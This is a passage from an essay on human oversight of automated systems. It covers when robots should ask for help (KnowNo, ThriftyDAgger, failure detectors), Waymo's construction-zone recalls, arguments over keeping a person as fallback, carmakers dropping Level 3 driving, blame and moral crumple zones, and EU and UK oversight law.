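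Zhang and colleagues conclude from 100 studies that unsafe human actions cluster in handovers and emergencies. They mapped how control can go wrong rather than counting accidents, so their conclusion does not show how often such errors happen. They propose displays that explain the ship's decisions and adapt to the operator's mental state. Explanations are useful whenever someone has to take over quickly, but adapting to the operator is more speculative because bodily signals predict awareness only weakly.

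At sea, as on the road, fan-out is a less reliable guide when vehicles need help at the same time. If a ship needs ten minutes of help after every 50 minutes alone, one operator can supervise six. That may work for six ships on different oceans, but if all six are in the same busy strait when fog comes in, they may need help at once.

### When should a robot ask?

A robot can reduce the load on its supervisors by asking only when the answer is worth the wait. The simplest method is an uncertainty threshold: the robot asks when its estimated chance of being right falls below a set value. Comparing costs gives a sensible value. Let *p* be the chance that the robot's own choice is right, *h* the chance that the person's answer is wrong, *E* the cost of an error and *A* the cost of a request, including the delay. Asking is better than acting alone if:

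(1 − *p*) × *E* > *A* + *h* × *E*

Suppose an error is as bad as 500 minutes of delay, a request causes one minute of delay, and people answer wrongly 1% of the time. The robot should then ask whenever *p* is below 98.8%. If a backlog increases the delay per request to 20 minutes, the robot should ask only when *p* is below 95%. This supports Waymo's decision to have its cars ask less during a blackout. But if an error could kill someone, *E* is so large that the backlog hardly changes the threshold, and the person's reliability matters most. A robot that can wait safely, like the car in front of the school bus, should also compare both choices with doing nothing.

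The calculation works only if the robot's estimate of *p* is accurate. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) addressed this with KnowNo, a method for robots that plan with a language model.

1. The designers collect example situations in which they know the right next step. For each one, they record the probability that the model gives to that step.
2. They choose a threshold that the right step usually reaches. For a 90% target with 99 examples, this is the tenth-lowest of the recorded probabilities.
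3. In a new situation, the model lists possible next steps, and the robot keeps every step whose probability reaches the threshold.
4. If exactly one step remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person.

Suppose the threshold is 25% and someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. If the model gives the plastic bowl 55% and the metal one 38%, the robot keeps both options and asks which one to use. If the person had said "the plastic bowl", the model might have given it 90%, and the robot would have gone ahead.

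The method guarantees that the remaining steps include the right one in at least 90% of new situations on average, as long as these resemble the examples. It does not limit how often the robot asks for help, so a robot with a poor model can meet the target by asking almost every time. In up to 10% of situations, the right step is missing, and if a single wrong step remains, the robot carries it out without asking. The guarantee also no longer holds when conditions change, for example if the traffic lights fail and the designers collected all their examples while the lights were working.

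In 2021, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues introduced ThriftyDAgger, a method for robots that learn movements from demonstrations. It is designed to use little of the supervisor's time. The robot asks for help when it estimates a low chance of completing the task, or when several trained versions of its controller disagree, which it treats as a sign that the situation is unfamiliar. The designer sets how much of the time the robot should ask, and the software adjusts its thresholds to match. Ten people tested the method by supervising three robots while doing a concentration task. The robots' performance was 80% higher than with the next best method, and the people's performance on their own task was 58% higher.

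A limit on interruptions makes a supervisor's workload easier to plan, but the software sets its thresholds for interrupting from past experience. In an event like the power cut, the old thresholds could produce far more requests than planned. If the software adjusted them to hold the rate down, it would suppress some requests that the robots need answered.

### Robots with learned movements

KnowNo chooses from a short list of steps described in words, but a network that turns images directly into movements has no such list, so newer methods look for other signs of trouble. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025), Xu, Nguyen and colleagues train a detector only on successful runs, and it raises an alarm when a run becomes too unusual. The alarm threshold changes over the course of the task, because a hand position that is normal near the end may be a sign of trouble at the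 start. This method avoids making a robot fail many times to collect examples, but it may also raise an alarm when the robot does the task in a new way that works.

*SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) takes another approach and detects failures in large networks that turn images and written instructions into movements. It is trained on the network's internal activity during successful and failed runs, and it estimates the chance of failure, including on tasks it was not trained on. Both detectors use a calibration step related to KnowNo's.

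A robot may also need to change when it asks for input if the person starts doing the task differently. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that updates the robot's uncertainty from the feedback it receives, so that the robot asks more often after such a change.

A detector for remote supervision has to give the alarm early enough to prevent the failure. If a robot would drop a glass two seconds after the first sign of trouble and the supervisor needs ten seconds to respond, the robot must be able to stop by itself and hold the glass safely. Tests that count only how many failures a detector catches can therefore overstate how many a supervisor could prevent.

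### The request that never comes

Lowering the threshold at which a robot asks for help prevents some errors, but each additional error prevented takes more requests. Suppose a robot would go wrong in 50 out of 1,000 situations. With one setting, it makes 145 requests and catches 45 of the 50 errors. With a more cautious setting, it makes 545 requests and catches 49. People must then answer 400 more requests to prevent four more errors, or 100 requests for each. That is worthwhile if the error is hitting a person, but not if it is leaving a parcel at the wrong door.

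Needless requests may do more harm than a count of them shows, because they can make people worse at answering the important ones. Nearly one request in three comes before a real error in the first setting, compared with one in eleven in the second. Agents who almost always find that the robot was right have reason to check less carefully, like the participants who missed most hazards when only one clip in a hundred contained one.

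No threshold for asking for help works when a robot is confident and wrong. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo reports that its cars drove past ramp closure signs into motorway construction zones in Phoenix six times in April 2026. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes. The software had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The report does not say whether any car asked for help, but when a car mistakes a closed lane for an open one, there is no obvious trigger for a request.

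Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles to update their software. The update was meant to help the cars recognise construction zones and slow down when they might be in one, and to let remote staff help more once a car had entered. Three cars later drove into another closure, on Highway 101. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that California barred Waymo from its freeways starting 11 November. Waymo said the incidents near that site had caused no collisions or injuries.

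Later that month, Waymo issued another recall, described in Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, for problems at closed freeway lanes and at junctions where a person directs traffic by hand. The second problem complicates the remedy for the power cut, because police officers often direct traffic when signals fail, as they did in San Francisco. A car that sends fewer requests for help at dark junctions saves the agents' time, but if it also misreads an officer's gestures, the agents have fewer chances to correct it.

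Somebody other than the robot therefore has to be able to report a problem. Road authorities could send planned closures to the company, and a police officer at the scene could have a direct line, separate from the queue for routine requests. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same place, which is how seven of them ended up among the cones in one day. A person who watches the fleet for such patterns, rather than waiting for individual cars to request help, could close that stretch of road to the other cars after the first one or two go wrong.

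## Should a person be the fallback at all?

Drivers, test-car operators and remote agents act as the fallback when automation cannot complete a task. Some critics of this arrangement would remove the person's duty to take over, others would give the person more of the task to do, and others would keep the automation but improve the information it provides.

### Let the machine reach safety alone

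Waymo gave up on cars that hand control back to a driver and decided to build cars that need no driver. John Krafcik, then its chief executive, told reporters in 2017 that the company changed course because cameras in 2013 tests had filmed people napping, putting on make-up and using their phones at up to 56 mph.

The case for this choice holds even if drivers are careful. Any driver may faint, so a car needs a minimal risk manoeuvre for when nobody responds, as UN Regulation 157 requires. If this manoeuvre works well, asking the driver first may add little. Suppose a car detects 900 out of 1,000 failures, and its emergency stop works 90% of the time. When the car asks for help, 80% of drivers take over well, 10% take over and make a mistake, and 10% do not respond.

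| Arrangement | Failures handled safely |
|---|---|
| The driver must take over, and the car cannot stop itself | 720 |
| The car stops itself without asking | 810 |
| The car asks, and stops itself if the driver does not respond | 801 |

Asking first makes the result slightly worse, because only 89% of the drivers who respond do well, while the stop works 90% of the time. With better drivers or a less reliable stop, asking first would help. These numbers are hypothetical, but a designer has to make this comparison.

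None of these arrangements handles the 100 failures that the car does not detect, and as Bainbridge pointed out, removing the operator does not remove the designers' errors. Waymo removed the driver but still employs remote agents, who have taken over part of the fallback role.

### Keep the person at work

The opposite remedy is to automate less, or to automate the gathering and analysis of information and leave decisions to people. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens recommended something close to this in 2000 for decisions where a mistake would have serious consequences, and Kaber and Endsley argued for intermediate levels of automation. Someone who chooses the actions is more likely to stay in the loop, and may notice a failure that the machine has not detected.

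This remedy can make everyday work worse. Wilson and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies of decision systems, which found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Working together improved results where people were better than the AI and worsened them where the AI was better. Leaving decisions to a person who is worse at them, to keep that person ready for a rare emergency, could therefore cause frequent small errors. But studies of everyday decisions do not measure the benefit of that readiness, and its size is uncertain because the lumberjack effect is disputed.

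### Make the machine report like a colleague

In *The "Problem" with Automation* (1990), the cognitive scientist Donald Norman blamed poor feedback rather than too much automation. He compared a captain who hands control to the autopilot with one who hands it to the first officer. Neither captain is flying any more, but a first officer who had to steer harder and harder to keep the aircraft level would probably mention it. When a Boeing 747 lost engine power over the Pacific, its autopilot made such corrections without alerting the crew.

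Norman thought that automation was at an awkward stage because it could take over routine work but could not handle every abnormal situation or discuss it as a colleague would. Sarter and Woods reached a similar view from their studies of pilots, and treated automation surprises as failures of coordination between people and machines. If they are right, designers can keep the benefits of high automation as long as the machine shows clearly what it is doing and what it will do next.

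In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply related ideas to AI agents that carry out tasks on a computer. They argue that supervising such agents for long periods weakens the attention and skill that supervision requires, and that current designs make this worse. For example, users who have to approve one step after another may stop reading what they approve. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add deliberate pauses and displays that help people catch up with events. They want employers to rotate staff, train them to recognise fatigue and keep up their skills. Much of their evidence comes from writing and programming, so it applies only indirectly to robots, but a remote operations centre could easily adopt the measures proposed for employers.

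Better feedback has a limit, because a machine can report only what it has detected. Feedback may also fail to change what people expect, as with the drivers who crashed in Victor's experiment.

### Three machines

The best remedy depends on whether the machine can stop safely, how much time there is, and whether the person can have information the machine lacks.

| | Is stopping safe? | How much time is there? | Can the person know more? |
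|---|---|---|---|
| **Delivery robot** | Usually on a pavement, but not on a crossing | Minutes on the pavement, seconds in the road | Yes, about unusual events such as a street closure, but less about what is right beside the robot |
| **Surgical robot** | Often for a short time, but somebody still has to finish the operation | Seconds if the patient is bleeding, otherwise often minutes | Yes, about the patient's history and unusual anatomy |
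| **Car at motorway speed** | Only if the traffic behind can react | Often less than ten seconds | Rarely in a sudden emergency, more often when there is time to look |

A delivery robot can mostly look after its own safety if its designers plan for crossings. At 6 km/h, it needs about five seconds to cross an eight-metre road. If it stops halfway and the remote operator takes ten seconds to answer, a car approaching at 50 km/h travels about 140 metres in that time. The robot should therefore request help at the kerb, where waiting only delays the delivery. Once in the road, it should be able to finish crossing or turn back without help. Having the operator drive every crossing by hand would keep them alert, but one person could then look after far fewer robots. Showing the operator a view in both directions and the reason for the stop would let them answer sooner, with less effect on how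 many robots they can look after.

Until a surgical robot can deal with every complication, a surgeon has to be able to take over, because stopping would leave the patient in the middle of an operation. Surgery is the strongest case for keeping the person active. The surgeon could decide where to clip and cut while the robot makes the movements, and deciding would take up only a small part of the operation. Making these decisions would also help surgeons keep some of the skill they need to take over.

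A driver who has been reading is a poor fallback in a sudden emergency at speed. No display can give them enough time to react, so the car has to respond by itself. A takeover request makes more sense at a motorway exit, where the car can issue it well in advance and a driver who doesn't respond may only miss the exit. Keeping the driver active would mean having them drive by hand, with lane warnings and automatic emergency braking as support. This keeps the driver aware but gives up the free time that people want from automation.

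### Why carmakers are leaving Level 3

Conditional automation (Level 3) is the clearest case of making a person the fallback. Three large carmakers withdrew or shelved it in 2025 and 2026.

Mercedes-Benz was the first to sell such a system in the United States. According to Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*, the system, Drive Pilot, worked there only on certain highways in Nevada and California, at up to 40 mph, in daylight and good weather. It cost $2,500 a year. In January 2026, Mercedes left it out of the revised S-Class. A spokesperson said that it had little benefit for customers and that a more useful system would arrive within two or three years. By November, the plan had changed. In 快科技's *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company's technology chief, Jörg Burzer, says that Mercedes will skip Level 3 and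 go straight to Level 4, with production after 2030.

BMW introduced its own system in March 2024 as a €6,000 option, according to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*. The system worked at up to 60 km/h, and BMW dropped it from the revised 7 Series in 2026. BMWBlog quotes Joachim Post, BMW's head of development, as saying that demand was too low for the system to be profitable, but that BMW would pursue higher levels of automation once they made business sense.

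Stellantis called its system ready in February 2025 but never launched it. Three people familiar with the programme blamed high costs, technological challenges and doubts about demand, according to Reuters' *Stellantis shelves Level 3 driver-assistance program as it downscales software ambitions* (2025). The company gave limited demand as its only reason and said the technology was still available.

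None of the three companies publicly gave the difficulty of taking over as a reason. TechInsights' *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026) describes BMW's handover problem as "managed rather than solved", but this is a consultancy's opinion.

The handover problem may still have contributed to the weak demand. With the ten-second wait and braking rate in Regulation 157, a car needs about 200 metres to stop from 60 km/h and more than 500 from 130 km/h. A low speed limit therefore makes it much safer to rely on a driver who may not respond. It also restricts the system mainly to traffic jams, and many buyers will not think a system for traffic jams is worth €6,000. Sensors and national laws also limited these systems, so it is unclear how much of the restriction was due to the handover.

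S&P Global (2026) adds liability as a reason. At Level 3 and above, the manufacturer is liable while the system drives, whereas at Level 2 the driver remains responsible. Advanced Level 2 systems also need less hardware and can offer many of the same features. S&P Global expects them to spread much faster than Level 3 up to 2030, although it thinks cheaper sensors and better software will make later Level 3 systems more viable.

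Other companies are still moving towards Level 3. General Motors plans to introduce an eyes-off system on the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ and later on its large SUVs and pickups (Walford, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*, 2026). Volkswagen has launched Level 3 (Carscoops, *Volkswagen's Level 3 Debuts On Two Cars The West Will Never See*, 2026). The withdrawals are good evidence that the first systems sold badly, but we can't infer much from them about whether drivers could take over safely.

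Mercedes is expanding a system that can drive to an address while the driver keeps watch. Bierenkoven reports in *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere* that selected owners in California will get it from December 2026 and the rest of the United States in spring 2027. This is a step backwards for drivers in one respect, because they must again watch a machine that usually works.

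### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how blame for an accident can fall on a person who had little control over an automated system. Like the crumple zone that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people in a car, the nearest operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish's examples include Three Mile Island and Air France 447, where operators made mistakes but also had to cope with confusing displays and other people's design decisions.

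The Uber crash in Tempe is a more mixed case. Prosecutors charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but found no basis for criminal charges against the company. She had been looking at her phone, so she was not blameless, but she had not decided to remove the second crew member or to delay the car's braking. Elish's idea is most useful here for comparing how much blame each party received with how much control it had.

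Rules that require human oversight can create the same problem. Wilson and colleagues quote the researcher Ben Green's warning that such rules allow public agencies to adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability" for the harm. Fair investigators would ask whether the overseer could have seen the problem, had time to act and had the authority to stop the machine. If not, being on duty is a poor reason to blame them.

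Supporters of human oversight can reply that people do catch errors. The 13 other crews in the BEA's review all kept their aircraft within safe limits. Mitchell and colleagues severely criticise current oversight but still consider human oversight essential, because nobody can test everything an AI agent might do and some of its actions are irreversible. A person with real authority can also explain a decision afterwards and answer for it.

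This reply is a reason to keep people involved, but not to make the nearest person liable. Mercedes accepted full responsibility for accidents that happened while Drive Pilot was active, according to 快科技. A company that does this can still employ people to catch errors, and it has a financial reason to give them enough time and information. It lacks that reason if the operator takes the blame.

### Is human variability an asset?

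Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, defend the human role for a different reason. They call variation in how people work "an indispensable asset", whereas engineers often treat it as a source of error that training, procedures, design or automation should reduce. Designers have to imagine how the work will go, but the actual work always differs, and the system functions because people adapt to the difference.

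Richard Cook and David Woods, for example, studied anaesthetic teams who used a new system to monitor patients during heart surgery. Before each operation, technicians worked out which sensor fed which channel, labelled the channels, set the sensors to zero and arranged the display so that the team could follow rapid changes in blood pressure. The staff called the result the "normal" screen, though they had to recreate it every time. Anyone who saw only the finished screen might have thought the system worked well without this effort.

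Restricting what people learn can leave them unable to adapt. Hollnagel and Dekker give the example of the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing insisted that pilots of earlier 737s needed no further training to fly it, so the pilots had no chance to prepare for MCAS. Some critics still blamed them after the crashes.

An interface can restrict people in a similar way. A machine accepts a limited set of inputs, so its designers may make the user choose from a menu and act rather like a machine too. For example, a remote agent who can only answer "yes" or "no" cannot report that a query from the car is ambiguous. Adding "I can't tell, keep waiting" would make better use of the agent's judgement.

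Hollnagel and Dekker are persuasive about hidden work, but they do not measure how often people's adaptations help or cause harm. The Air France pilot who pulled the nose up was also departing from procedure. Hollnagel and Dekker's best example involves staff who handled the equipment before every operation and knew its faults. This supports keeping people involved in the work more than it supports calling on someone who has not been following it. A company that wants to remove the attendants from its robots should first find out what they do, including small repairs and workarounds that aren't in their job descriptions.

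### What the law asks of the person

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, which can include AI in surgical robots. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to spot anomalies, guard against relying too much on the system, interpret its output, override it and bring it to a safe halt. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

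A person with the power to override a system may not be able to do so in time. Mitchell and colleagues object that such oversight rules set out what overseers must do but barely address whether they realistically can. A manufacturer could meet this objection by testing typical users on failures they do not expect, rather than just checking that there is a stop button.

Under the 2024 text of the AI Act, the rules for most high-risk uses start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in products that already need outside safety approval start on 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, so manufacturers should check for later amendments before relying on the original dates. Cars come mainly under separate vehicle-approval law.

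The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, is more specific about autonomous mobile machines. Where supervision is relevant, the machine must give its supervisor a complete and accurate view of its movement and alert them to danger. The supervisor may remotely start it, stop it or move it to a safe position, but only while able to see the area directly or through a display. The machine must not run if the supervisory function is off. Under these rules, the machine remains responsible for its safety functions, and the supervisor has a narrow job and the information needed to do it. The rules could apply to a delivery robot unless vehicle law covers it.

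Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides responsibility most clearly. The government said in 2025 that it planned to bring the Act fully into effect from the second half of 2027. Under the Act, a car counts as driving autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately, so a manufacturer cannot call a car self-driving and also rely on a driver to watch it. Some cars will still need a "user-in-charge", a person inside who is fit to drive and can take over on request. While the car drives itself, the company behind the system is responsible for how it drives, and the user-in-charge is generally not liable.

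The car must give the user-in-charge enough time to take over and must deal safely with the situation if they don't respond. But the user's protection ends when that time runs out, so a person who misses the request can become legally responsible for a car they are not yet driving. How fair this is will depend on whether regulators base the time on average drivers or slow ones.
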